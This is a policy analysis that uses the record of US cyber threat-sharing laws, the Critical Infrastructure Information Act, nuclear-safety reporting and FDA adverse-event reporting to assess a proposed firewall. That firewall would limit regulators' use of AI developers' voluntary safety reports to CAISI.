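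The inspectors general of seven departments and agencies publish a joint report every two years. In the 2023 edition, they concluded that sharing had improved during 2021 and 2022, even though the number of indicators in AIS fell by 92% between those years. They were mainly judging whether agencies had better tools and easier access to each other's data, so their conclusion doesn't show that companies had become more open.

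Officials who received the data had many complaints. The inspector general's review of 2019 and 2020, the best years for participation, found that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. The Commerce Department reported in 2023 that much of the data came with no explanation of why an indicator was suspicious or whether it was still relevant.

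CISA responded by scoring each indicator so that users could filter out the weaker ones. The *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), from the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General, still recorded complaints. The Treasury's security team received some information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active. The Energy Department described "information-sharing fatigue" among industry partners who received too many indicators. In 2024, the AIS total rose tenfold, but the number of indicators the Justice Department received through AIS fell by a third.

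The private organizations that DHS inspectors interviewed for the latest review called AIS useful and effective. But the inspectors had asked 135 participants for their views and only 10 replied, none of them federal agencies. Participants who find AIS useless may also be less likely to reply.

These complaints describe a lack of candor that has little to do with fear. A computer can send an address in a fraction of a second, but an analyst needs an hour to explain why it matters, and the company gets nothing extra for the explanation. The Act's protections change neither the time required nor the reward. An AI developer could likewise send CAISI thousands of raw test transcripts and leave its small staff to work out which ones mattered.

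### The fears that remained

The Justice Department told inspectors that some companies and industries believed cooperating with law enforcement "may lead to negative business and regulatory consequences". It had told them much the same two years earlier. The bar on regulatory use was supposed to remove this fear, but the fear was still being reported in December 2025, when the bar was ten years old.

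The fear may be reasonable, because cooperating with law enforcement usually means more than sending indicators. When the FBI helps a company after a break-in, its agents may see servers, internal emails and a list of uninstalled patches. The Act protects indicators and defensive measures, but most of that material is neither, so a company could trust the firewall completely and still worry about what it doesn't cover.

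Other companies may not know or believe what the Act promises. The same list of barriers includes fear of antitrust trouble, although the Act explicitly exempts the sharing of indicators from federal antitrust law. If companies still worry about a danger that Congress removed ten years ago, the text of a law is not enough to reassure them. CAISI would have to explain its firewall to developers' lawyers, and probably show over several years that it works.

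This evidence is thin, however. It consists of Justice Department officials' impressions of what companies think. The inspectors did not count the companies or test whether the worried ones shared less.

DHS reported that federal agencies also hesitated to put information into the public feed, and some preferred to share only with each other. In 2023, the Commerce Department cited a concern that CISA might pass information on. The Defense and Justice Departments worried about exposing ongoing operations. None of these agencies has to fear a deception suit from a state attorney general, so losing control of information seems to be a strong reason in itself to withhold it. This concern resembles AI developers' worries about leaks and rivals.

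### Six weeks without the law

The Act expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Companies could still share threat data during the lapse, but the Act's protections did not cover what they sent, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. If the protections matter, sharing should have dropped in October and recovered after mid-November.

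The inspectors' published counts cannot show whether it did. Their joint report of December 2025 came out a month after the first lapse but covers only 2023 and 2024. If they keep to their schedule, the next edition will appear in December 2027. Even that may give only yearly totals, in which any effect of a six-week lapse would be easy to miss.

The widely reported claims about the lapse are predictions. Before it happened, CISA officials told the DHS inspector general that expiry would probably reduce the volume of indicators. They also said they would have to decide whether AIS was still worth about $1 million a month, though the agency had no immediate plans to close it. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies might be less willing to share and that the market for some cybersecurity services might collapse. In November 2026, 35 industry groups urged Congress to renew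 the Act (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). These groups know their members but have an interest in keeping the immunity, so their forecast can't replace a count of the indicators shared.

CISA could do a fairly simple check with its own logs by comparing what each company using AIS in September 2025 sent in September, October and December. It would have to leave out government agencies and report the dominant private platform separately. The same months of 2024 would show whether sharing normally changes in the autumn.

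The result would still need caution because much of the federal government shut down over the same six weeks, which could have reduced sharing by itself. Automated feeds also keep running until someone turns them off, and many companies probably expected Congress to restore the law soon, so a small drop would not prove that the protections are unimportant. A large drop would show that they matter as a package, but not which ones matter, because they all lapsed together.

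Congress has renewed the Act only for short periods since then. An appropriations law extended it to September 30, 2026, and a stopgap then extended it to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The law has lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*). The second lapse probably followed the January deadline.

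As of December 5, 2026, the Act is in force but expires in six days. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035 through the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The White House has favored a ten-year renewal, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

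That dispute is not about the firewall, but it could cause the firewall to lapse. A CAISI firewall with a three-year or five-year limit would run the same risk, so developers would have to plan for a gap even if most members of Congress supported the protection.

### Separating the use restriction from the other protections

Before 2015, companies' lawyers advised against sharing because they feared liability and antitrust trouble, according to a Lawfare account of the Act's origins. The account does not list regulators among the main worries. Industry groups are now campaigning for renewal, and news reports describe their goal as keeping the liability protections. If companies cared most about the use restriction, it would probably feature more prominently in these accounts.

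The Act's own structure offers another clue, because the protections vary with the recipient.

| Recipient | Immunity from suits over the sharing | Bar on regulatory use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DHS, through its official process | Yes | Yes |
| The company's own federal regulator, about a cyber threat | Yes | Yes |
| The FBI or another agency directly | Usually no | Yes |
| Another company | Yes | Only if that company passes the information to the government |

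A company that sends an indicator straight to the FBI usually has the firewall without the immunity. The Justice Department says some companies are not comfortable with that route, though they should be fairly comfortable with it if the firewall were what they mainly wanted. This comparison is rough because a company may avoid the FBI for many other reasons. An agency could improve it by counting how many indicators companies send by each route and asking companies that use only one route why they do so.

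Anonymity also protects companies that use AIS. CISA cannot reveal a company's identity to other federal agencies without the company's consent, and an upgrade completed in March 2022 lets submitters remain anonymous. A regulator who does not know which company sent an indicator can hardly use it against that company, whether or not a law forbids it. Anonymity therefore probably provides much of the protection that the firewall is meant to provide. It would protect companies much less at CAISI, because there are few frontier developers and CAISI has to know whose filter is broken before it can help fix it.

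The government seems to have rarely used shared indicators against anyone. The Act allows prosecutors to use them for certain crimes, but senior prosecutors of computer break-ins told the inspectors that they could not recall any case in which shared information served as evidence. The Justice Department does not keep count, so this evidence rests on the prosecutors' memory. It also covers only criminal cases, not the regulatory uses that the firewall restricts. The inspectors were not asked to find out whether any regulator had misused an indicator or dropped a case because of the firewall.

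The use restriction probably accounts for only a small part of whatever sharing the Act produced. Companies were more worried about other risks than about regulatory action, anonymity removed much of the regulatory risk, and a typical indicator gives a regulator little to act on. The shield effect has probably been small for this last reason too. A malicious internet address is rarely evidence that the company reporting it broke the law, so regulators lose little by being unable to use it.

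Neither half of that judgment applies to AI. A developer's account of its own failed safeguard is much more useful to a regulator than an indicator is, so the developer has more to gain from a firewall and the public has more to lose. The 2015 Act doesn't prove that firewalls bring in information or that they do no harm, because neither claim was seriously tested under it.

### CIRCIA combines a duty to report with a limit on use

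Congress eventually stopped relying on companies to volunteer accounts of their own break-ins, and in 2022 it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Two attacks had shown how little the government knew. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers hid malicious code in widely used network software. The other was a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier. Companies in critical sectors will have to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

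The 2015 Act encourages a constant exchange of warnings that might prevent an attack, while CIRCIA requires an occasional one-way report about an attack that has already happened. A CIRCIA report is much closer to what CAISI would want to hear about a broken filter. When Congress passed CIRCIA, the 2015 Act's firewall and other protections had been in force for more than six years, and Congress still concluded that it needed a mandate to get a complete picture. That was a political judgment and not a measurement, but it counts against the idea that legal protection alone gets companies to report bad news.

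CIRCIA also has a firewall, although it makes reporting mandatory. Governments may not use a report to regulate the company that filed it, including through enforcement. The bar covers only information that a government obtained "solely" through the report, so a regulator who hears about the same incident from a customer or finds it during an inspection can act on that evidence. The bar also does not apply to a regulator that lets companies satisfy its own reporting rule by filing with CISA. Officials may still use a report to investigate or prosecute a crime arising from the incident, according to the copy of the statute on CustomsMobile.

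A firewall can still be useful when reporting is mandatory, because a company can file a report that is late, vague or incomplete, or persuade itself that an incident was not "substantial" and file nothing. The firewall gives it less reason to do any of this. A penalty for failing to report would address the same problem by giving companies more reason to report.

In the broken-filter case, this design would differ from every AI bill discussed earlier. The company would have to tell CAISI about the failure. The state attorney general could not cite the report, but she could sue if a customer complained or her own staff found the flaw. The company could not gain protection for the underlying fact by rushing to disclose it.

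The word "solely" only partly resolves the problem of derivative use. If the attorney general tested the filter just because of the report, CIRCIA's wording would give her a better argument than the CAISI clauses would, but it leaves open who has to prove where the idea for the test came from.

Courts and researchers cannot yet judge how well the design works, because CISA has not finished the rule that puts the duty into effect. The agency missed its statutory deadline and then aimed for September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House on October 1 (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026), and the rule was still awaiting review on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Meanwhile, CISA has expanded its existing incident form to collect more detail about attackers' techniques.

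Once the rule takes effect, CISA could compare the first year of compulsory reports with what the same companies told it voluntarily the year before. If companies that used to report no serious incidents began reporting them, that would give some idea of how much went unreported despite a decade of legal protection.

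## Checking the record: protected critical infrastructure information

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 (the 2002 Act) covers information that resembles the email about the broken filter much more than a threat indicator does. Congress passed it a year after the September 11 attacks, as part of the law that created DHS. Congress wanted the owners of power grids, pipelines, banks and water systems to tell the government where their own systems were weak. Unlike the 2015 cyber law, the 2002 Act has no end date.

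Suppose a power company discovers that cutting two particular cables could black out a city for a week, and no law requires it to report this. DHS could use the information to warn other utilities with the same layout. A saboteur, a plaintiff or a regulator could use it too, so the company may prefer to say nothing.

### How a report becomes protected

A company gets the Act's protection only if it follows a procedure. GAO's *Information Sharing* (2006) describes how it worked in the program's early years:

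1. The company sends its report to a special DHS office with an "express statement" that it is volunteering the information and expects protection under the Act. It also certifies that the information is not normally public. If the express statement is missing, the office destroys the report and asks the company to submit it again.
2. The office gives the report a tracking number and acknowledges it within 30 days.
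3. Staff check whether the report meets the Act's definition, which covers non-public information about the security of critical infrastructure. A company whose report falls short gets 30 days to add to it, and can also withdraw it. A report that passes becomes "protected critical infrastructure information".
4. The office lists the report in a catalog that describes it without revealing anything sensitive.
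5. An official who wants to read it needs training and a work-related reason. Other agencies need accreditation before they can store a copy, and a state can't pass the report to another state without the company's written consent.

At the time, only reports that went straight to DHS qualified. If a defense contractor told the Defense Department about a weakness, the department could not protect the report under the Act or forward it to DHS for protection.

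This is more work than emailing CAISI, but the company finds out early whether DHS considers the report protected. Under the CAISI clauses, it might not learn whether its email qualified until a dispute arose.

### What officials may do with the report

The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2024), exempts the report from FOIA and limits its use. If the company submitted the report in good faith, neither a government nor a private party may use it "directly" in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. Outside civil lawsuits, federal and state officials may use it to investigate or prosecute crimes. Federal officials may otherwise use it only for the Act's purposes, and state officials only to protect infrastructure.

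| Who wants to act on the cable report | What the Act allows |
| --- | --- |
| A state attorney general suing the company | She can't use the report in court, but she can use evidence she obtained elsewhere |
| A customer suing over a blackout | The same |
| A prosecutor | Using the report in a criminal investigation or trial |
| A federal agency writing a security rule for utilities | Probably using the report, since the rule would protect infrastructure |
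| A federal agency setting electricity prices | Nothing, because prices have no connection to the Act's purposes |

The CAISI clauses don't limit private plaintiffs, so the 2002 Act restricts lawsuits more. The Act also leaves more room for safety rules, because the CAISI clauses could obstruct even industry-wide ones.

It is less clear whether the restrictions block fines. A "civil action" normally means a lawsuit, so an agency that can impose fines without going to court would face only the limit on the purposes for which it can use the information. It could argue that fining a careless utility is a permitted use because it protects infrastructure.

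The Act is also unclear about derivative use. If the attorney general sent an engineer to inspect the cables because of the report, she could argue that the engineer's findings are separate evidence, since the Act bars only direct use in court. But the limit on what state officials may do with the report doesn't contain the word "directly", so sending the engineer may break the law. The company would have little remedy, because the Act gives it no right to sue. The criminal penalties, which include up to a year in prison, apply to federal employees who disclose protected information, not to officials who misuse it.

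The text is clearer about facts that the government can get in other ways, an issue the CAISI clauses leave open. A voluntary submission does not satisfy a duty to report under another law, so a company can't replace a mandatory report with a protected one. Under the U.S. Code's definitions, information that a company submits to obtain a license or during a regulatory proceeding does not count as voluntary. Anyone may still obtain the same information independently and use it in any lawful way. In the filter case, a similar clause would probably let the attorney general use test results that she subpoenaed from the company.

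### The argument from nuclear safety

The idea that the government should protect volunteered information so that companies keep supplying it predates the Act. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to review their plants and spread lessons from mishaps. INPO voluntarily gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports that drew on candid comments from plant employees, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project requested some of these reports under FOIA, and the NRC refused.

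FOIA exempts confidential business information, but under a 1974 precedent, the NRC had to show that releasing the reports would impair its ability to get such information or cause competitive harm. Two panels of the federal appeals court in Washington found the evidence inadequate. In 1992 the full court changed the test by seven votes to four, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) recounts. Under the new test, the exemption covers information that a company volunteers and would not customarily release, without proof that disclosure would do harm. The majority reasoned that the government's interest in volunteered information lies in its "continued availability". The four dissenters objected that the rule departed from precedent, conflicted with FOIA's purpose and took no account of what the information was about.

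In 2019 the Supreme Court also made it easier to keep other business information secret. It dropped the requirement to show substantial competitive harm, but left open whether the government must have promised confidentiality, according to Bloomberg Law's *Impact of 2019 FOIA Litigation on Private Parties* (2020). An AI developer that wants to rely on this exemption should therefore get a written promise of confidentiality from CAISI.

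### Did secrecy keep the nuclear reports candid?

The court never had to test its prediction. The NRC could demand this kind of information, so it could probably have kept some reports coming without secrecy. It is harder to know whether compulsory or public reports would have been as frank. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), INPO officials predicted that publicity would make utilities defensive and less open, and lead them to aim for the legal minimum instead of excellence. This is plausible, but INPO had an interest in secrecy, and there were no public evaluations to compare with the confidential ones.

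INPO also had reasons unrelated to the NRC for collecting candid information. The utilities had created it to improve safety through peer pressure, and an insurer they sponsored received its plant evaluations. INPO would probably have kept writing these evaluations even if the NRC had lost access to them.

The NRC went beyond confidentiality and adopted something close to a firewall. Its inspectors had to read INPO's evaluation of their plant, but its manual told them not to keep or copy the evaluation or use it as a basis for regulatory action. This also left inspectors with no copies that could be requested under FOIA. The exception was that if an evaluation raised a question that could substantially affect safety in the short term, the inspector could ask the utility what it had done about the problem, with a senior official's approval. Neither CAISI clause has such an exception.

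The regulator seems to have given up little under the arrangement, but it also learned little. NRC staff told GAO that INPO's findings were very general and that inspectors usually already knew about any serious problem. They couldn't name a case in which reading an evaluation had led to follow-up. The NRC stationed inspectors at the plants, carried out about 6,000 inspections a year and required utilities to report events such as shutdowns. CAISI has no comparable sources inside AI companies, so a developer's volunteered findings would be more useful to it, and a regulator barred from using them would lose more.

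The public did lose some information. Over two years, the NRC decided about 12 times not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry in private. One of those notices would have covered badly adjusted relief valves at three plants. The NRC issued about 180 notices in that period, so it withheld roughly one in sixteen. GAO recommended that the NRC stop withholding notices for this reason. Much of the underlying information was still available in utilities' public event reports.

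In 1982 the NRC also cut back a small program of special inspections, from ten in 1981 to between three and six a year, because INPO was doing similar reviews. A firewall does not require such cuts, but an evaluator that receives regular voluntary reports may see less need to do its own checks.

### From the Year 2000 bug to the 2002 Act

In 1998, many computers stored years as two digits and might fail on January 1, 2000. Companies' lawyers worried that any statement about whether a product was ready could become evidence in a lawsuit, so Congress restricted the use of such statements in court through the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act. The act also let federal agencies make special requests for information, and the answers were exempt from FOIA. Neither agencies nor private parties could use the answers in a civil action, directly or indirectly, but both could still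 get the same facts by other legal means.

The date change caused few serious failures, but this is weak evidence that the law worked, because companies had spent years on repairs. They also had a fixed deadline and a strong interest in knowing whether their suppliers were ready. An AI developer has less reason to want its rivals to share information.

The 2002 Act borrowed much of this structure but dropped the word "indirectly", which narrowed its protection in court. Congress broadened the bill in other respects. President Bush had proposed only a FOIA exemption for information about vulnerabilities. A House committee extended the protection to a much broader category of information and added some of the safeguards industry wanted, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

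### Few companies used it at first

DHS began accepting reports in February 2004. GAO found in its 2006 review that DHS had received 289 by that January. Staff had validated 266, rejected 14 and were still checking 8, and the submitter had withdrawn the other one. The validated reports included assessments of weaknesses at individual sites in the energy, food, banking and chemical industries, which is the kind of unfavorable information Congress wanted.

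That is about 12 reports a month from all the country's critical industries. DHS had tried to attract more by printing thousands of brochures and fact sheets, briefing industry groups and opening an online portal. It had also trained about 750 people to handle protected information, nearly three for every validated report.

GAO interviewed officials and industry groups to find out why owners held back. One reason was fear that the government would use their reports for legal or regulatory action, even though the Act limited such use. No court had yet upheld the protections, and DHS had missed three deadlines for its final rule. Owners also worried about leaks and couldn't control which federal officials saw their reports.

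Other obstacles had little to do with punishment. DHS had not said what information it needed or how it would use it, and owners saw few benefits from sharing it. A council of industry information-sharing groups had earlier suggested that practical and business considerations were perhaps the greatest barriers, because the risks of sharing were easier to foresee than the benefits. CAISI could reduce this problem without a firewall by telling developers which failed tests it wants reported and what help it will give in return.

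Two cases give fairly direct evidence that legal protection can bring in information that people would otherwise withhold. In one, DHS cybersecurity officials said a report was important to an investigation and that the owners would not have provided it without the Act. In the other, a state withheld information from the Federal Emergency Management Agency until the agency could protect it, and the information later contributed to advice on dam security. But the evidence comes from the officials who received the information, one supplier was a government, and neither case separates the effect of the limits on use from the effect of the promise of secrecy.

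Other users found the information less useful. The NSA used protected information once and said it had not changed the conclusions of its investigation. DHS's own intelligence office had not found the reports essential, since it mainly dealt with immediate threats. The department had issued no warnings based on them.

These figures describe a new program under temporary rules, so they may not reflect how it works today. DHS issued its final rule in September 2006, and GAO later recorded that DHS had followed GAO's recommendation to tell companies what information it needed. Anyone who wants to copy the program should ask CISA, which now runs it, for recent yearly counts by industry and for examples of weaknesses that owners fixed as a result.

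### Critics feared that companies would hide hazards

In 2002, critics objected that a company could use the Act to hide evidence. The definition covers any "planned or past operational problem" with critical infrastructure, so a chemical company might send DHS its file on a dangerous leak and claim that it was protected. Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, called the provision the most severe weakening of FOIA in its 36-year history. He and two colleagues had negotiated a narrower version, which exempted submitted records from FOIA but did not restrict their use in lawsuits.

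The clearest test of this fear involved a county government. In June 2006 the California First Amendment Coalition, an open-government group, asked Santa Clara County for its digital base map, which combines property boundaries and tax data with streets, buildings and aerial photographs. The county charged for the map, and the coalition estimated that the property data alone would cost about $250,000. The county refused to release the map, and the coalition sued in October.

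The county sought protection for the map as critical infrastructure information only after that. In January 2007 it told the court that it was submitting the map to the state's homeland security office, and DHS eventually validated the submission. The coalition's director said that the county wanted to protect its fees. The county's chief information officer said in Nextgov's *Putting security on the map* (2007) that she was new to the job and wanted to understand what data the county held.

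The county argued that federal protection overrode California's public-records law, but it lost on appeal in February 2009 in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court of Santa Clara County* (McAdams, 2009). The Act exempts protected information from state records laws "if provided to a State or local government", and the county had supplied the map, not received it. The court held that submitting information does not change its status in the submitter's own hands. It added that if the county's own copy were protected, the county could use it only for the few purposes that the Act allows. The county would presumably have had to stop using the map for property taxes.

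The county also failed to show that state law justified secrecy on security grounds. It said that terrorists could use the map to find the pipelines that carry San Francisco's water. An expert for the coalition answered that the map showed only the strips of land around the pipes, which the county could remove before releasing the map. The county had also sold the map to 18 buyers, three of them private, which made its fears harder to believe.

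CP&DR's *County's Attempt To Withhold GIS Base Map Rejected* (2009) reports that a lawyer for the county complained that the ruling left "a gaping loophole", because anyone could now get the information from whoever had sent it to DHS. He had a point about public bodies. A power company is less exposed, since public-records laws normally do not cover its private files, though a subpoena might. But if the protection also covered the sender's own copy, anyone could hide a document by submitting it to the government.

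The ruling supports reading a firewall as protecting the evaluator's copy, not the underlying fact. It would not settle the question for the AI bills, because it came from a state court and depended on the words "if provided to", which the CAISI clauses don't contain.

The county released the map in September 2009, more than three years after the coalition asked for it, according to *Santa Clara County Releases Its Geodata* (2009). The county had also fought over copyright and fees, so the homeland security claim doesn't explain the whole delay. Still, even a weak claim of protection can help delay a release for years. DHS's validation did not prevent this, even though the map was full of ordinary public data, such as the assessed values of family homes.

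There is little evidence of other attempts. A reader of the First Amendment Coalition's *CFAC v. Santa Clara County and Critical Infrastructure Information* (2009) reported that another California agency had refused a request on similar grounds. Greenwich, Connecticut, withheld its map data on security grounds without invoking the Act, and lost in the state's supreme court in 2005 for lack of evidence.

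All three examples involve public bodies, whose refusals can end up in court. A company that used the Act to hide a hazard would be harder to catch, because people rarely sue over a document they don't know exists. CISA could look for such cases by checking how often companies submitted a report soon after the start of an investigation or lawsuit involving the same site.

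## Checking the record: drug, device and hospital safety reports

In American medicine, regulators may act on some safety reports but not others. A drug company must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about serious new side effects, and the FDA can take the drug off the market in response. A hospital can choose to report its mistakes to a private safety organization, and neither regulators nor injured patients can normally obtain that report. For about two decades, some medical device makers sent the FDA reports that the public could not see.

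### From a patient's reaction to a new warning

Suppose a patient dies of liver failure while taking a new arthritis drug whose label mentions only raised liver enzymes. The eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, the government's online text of 21 CFR 314.80, sets out most of what has to happen next:

1. The patient's doctor tells the manufacturer or the FDA. About 85% of reports go to manufacturers, according to Andrews (2015), in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*.
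2. The company checks whether the reaction is both serious and unexpected. A death is always serious. Liver failure is unexpected here because it is much worse than anything on the label.
3. If the reaction is both, the company has 15 calendar days from first hearing of it to tell the FDA. It does not have to believe that the drug was to blame. It must also investigate, and send anything new within another 15 days.
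4. Most other reactions go into periodic reports, which the company files every quarter for three years after approval and then once a year.
5. The FDA adds the report to its database and looks for signals, meaning patterns that might point to an unknown risk.
6. If the evidence is strong enough, the FDA can require a new warning, restrict the drug or withdraw it.

This work is called pharmacovigilance. A common way to find a signal is to compare shares of reports. If 3% of the reports on the arthritis drug mention liver failure and only 0.5% of the reports on other drugs do, the ratio is six, and someone should read the individual cases. The ratio does not measure the risk to a patient, because the database has no count of the people who took the drug without problems. Priessnitz (2026), in *What FAERS Anaphylaxis Data Can and Cannot Tell Biologic Prescribers*, warns doctors not to choose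 between drugs based on these shares.

The FDA processes about 6 million reports a year on drugs, devices, vaccines, food and the other products it regulates. In March 2026 it began moving them into a single public database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. The agency also publishes lists of the possible risks it has spotted, as its *Archived Quarterly Reports* show.

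After an internal investigation, the FDA in November 2026 ordered the makers of 12 GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes Ozempic and Zepbound, to add a warning about a rare eye condition (Coffey, 2026, *FDA orders new eye risk be listed on a dozen GLP-1s*). A drug company that files a report therefore knows that it may be helping to build a case against its own product.

### The company may deny that the drug was at fault

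When the FDA wrote the rule in the 1980s, it expected companies to hold back for fear of prosecution or lawsuits, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2013). The AI firewall responds to the same worry, but the FDA's answer was much more modest. Under paragraph (l) of the rule, a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the company "need not admit, and may deny" that it is one.

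This disclaimer limits only what a report means, so the company can still argue that the patient would have fallen ill anyway. Unlike a firewall, it doesn't limit who may use the report. The FDA can still base a warning on it, and nothing in the paragraph stops a plaintiff from citing it.

A disclaimer is very useful when the cause is uncertain, as it usually is with a single sick patient. It would be less useful to the AI company with the broken filter, because the company told CAISI in its email that the filter failed in 12 of 30 tries in its own experiment. The company could hardly deny the failure. It could still dispute that the failure had hurt anyone, but a deception case would depend on what the company knew and what it told customers.

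The FDA inspects companies to check that they meet their duty to report. Companies must have written procedures for handling reports and keep their records for ten years. Under an old FDA inspection manual, if a company has too many reports to check, inspectors should focus on the drugs most likely to produce unexpected reactions. If a company fails to report, the FDA can withdraw approval of the drug, though this seems unlikely in practice. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter for patients, urged the agency to start using this power after researchers found that many reports were late.

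### Deaths took longest to reach the FDA

Those researchers were Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic. For *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (2015), they analyzed more than 1.6 million reports that companies had filed over ten years. Companies met the 15-day deadline about 90% of the time. They were slower when the patient had died:

| Time from company to FDA | Reports without a death | Reports with a death |
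| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 to 90 days | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| More than 90 days | 4% | Almost 6% |

About 12% of the reports involving a death were late, versus about 9% of the others. Almost 40,000 reports took longer than six months. The researchers saw no practical reason for delays that long, even though a death may take longer to investigate, because the FDA wants the raw information and does not ask companies to judge its accuracy first.

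The real record may be worse, because the study relied on the dates companies gave for receiving each report and could not include reports they never filed. Andrews explains that a company can also avoid the deadline by classing a reaction as less than serious, and the FDA has sent warning letters about both practices. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*, Rita Redberg, the editor of the journal that published the study, said the FDA had taken no disciplinary action over late reports.

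The pattern matters for AI because it appears even where the law requires companies to report by a short deadline. Most reports arrived on time even though the regulator could act on them, so the prospect of regulatory action does not by itself make companies stop reporting. But the reports that could damage a product most were the most likely to be late. The study cannot separate fear of the FDA from fear of lawsuits, bad publicity or lost sales, and a firewall would address only the first.

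*Global pharmacovigilance reporting* compares five regulators and finds that the 15-day deadline is the requirement they share most closely. It notes a difference in China, where companies must also give preliminary notice within 24 hours if a drug may have caused a death. This leaves a company less time to consider how bad the news looks before reporting it.

### Most reactions never become reports

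Missing reports are a much bigger problem than late ones. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study searched intensively for drug reactions and checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. In studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

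Most of this gap concerns doctors, who in the United States, unlike manufacturers, have no duty to report. The 6% and 90% figures measure different things, so they don't show how much a duty raises reporting. Hazell and Shakir counted reactions that nobody reported. The 90% describes how quickly companies passed on the reports they eventually filed, and their records also lack any reaction that a doctor never mentioned to anyone.

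Regulators are probably not the main reason doctors fail to report drug reactions, since a doctor's report is usually about somebody else's product. More often, the doctor may not suspect the drug or may not have time to fill in the form. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, a 2026 review, still describes reactions that doctors recognize at the bedside but that never reach the national system.

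People seem to report drug reactions sooner when they know what to look for. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measured how long after a patient's reaction the FDA received a report, before and after the FDA published an advisory about the risk.

| Drug | Median delay before the advisory | Median delay afterward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telithromycin | 327.5 days | 16 days |
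| Varenicline | 173 days | 57 days |
| Exenatide | 238 days | 87 days |

People reported much faster after the regulator told them what it was worried about, which is some support for having CAISI tell developers which failed tests it wants to hear about. But three drugs are a small sample, and an advisory also brings news coverage and lawyers, which may have prompted some of the reports.

Many of the reports that do arrive leave out basic facts, so a duty to report by a deadline evidently does not guarantee a useful report. *Mining the FAERS database reveals new safety signals for 120 mg denosumab* looked at more than 10,000 reports on a cancer drug and could determine how long after treatment the reaction began in only 29% of them. Priessnitz describes a similar gap in reports of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The public listings had no reliable information on when the reaction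 started or which dose had set it off, so doctors could not use them to decide how long to watch a patient after an injection.

### The evidence that companies kept to themselves

The best-documented concealment involves companies' own research, not individual patients' reactions. At a meeting of FDA advisers, the maker of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during heart surgery, did not disclose a safety database it owned. The FDA later said so in a public health advisory, according to *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers*.

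This kind of evidence is harder to obtain through a reporting rule. When a study of a drug already on the market finds a reaction, the 15-day reporting duty applies only if the company concludes that there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it. The company that would suffer from the finding therefore decides whether it must be reported. The broken filter is closer to this case than to the patient with liver failure, because the bad news comes from the company's own tests and nobody outside the company has seen it.

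Penalties for concealment can be large when the government does act. According to the same study, three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines over four drugs, in part for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about very serious reactions. GlaxoSmithKline paid $3 billion to settle charges involving several drugs, including one that it had withheld safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia. The FDA later concluded that Avandia did not raise the risk of heart trouble and lifted its special restrictions on the drug. Companies may therefore have reason to withhold even findings that turn out to be false alarms, because sales suffer before the error is discovered.

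Private lawsuits have also uncovered evidence that regulators did not have. In 2010, lawyers found a manufacturer's 1993 report showing that mice given gadodiamide, a dye for medical scans, had developed fibrosis, a scarring of tissue. The CAISI clauses in the June draft and H.R. 9363 do not bind private plaintiffs, so lawsuits could still uncover such evidence. Adding protection from lawsuits to win over nervous developers would remove this way of finding it.

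None of this shows what drug companies would have done behind a firewall. The FDA might have received the aprotinin database sooner if it had promised not to act on it. But the FDA wanted the database so it could decide whether doctors should keep using the drug, and that promise would have defeated the purpose.

### Device reports that only the FDA could read

Medical device makers also have to report injuries and malfunctions, normally one by one, and the reports go into a public database called MAUDE. In 1997 the FDA began exempting some devices under a program called alternative summary reporting, which let their makers send quarterly summaries to an internal database instead. The FDA granted 108 exemptions, according to MedTech Dive. The program was meant to make reviewing well-known risks more efficient, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*.

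In March 2019, Kaiser Health News (now KFF Health News) revealed that the internal database had received at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016 alone. They involved about 100 kinds of device, including surgical staplers. Deaths still had to go into MAUDE, but serious injuries did not.

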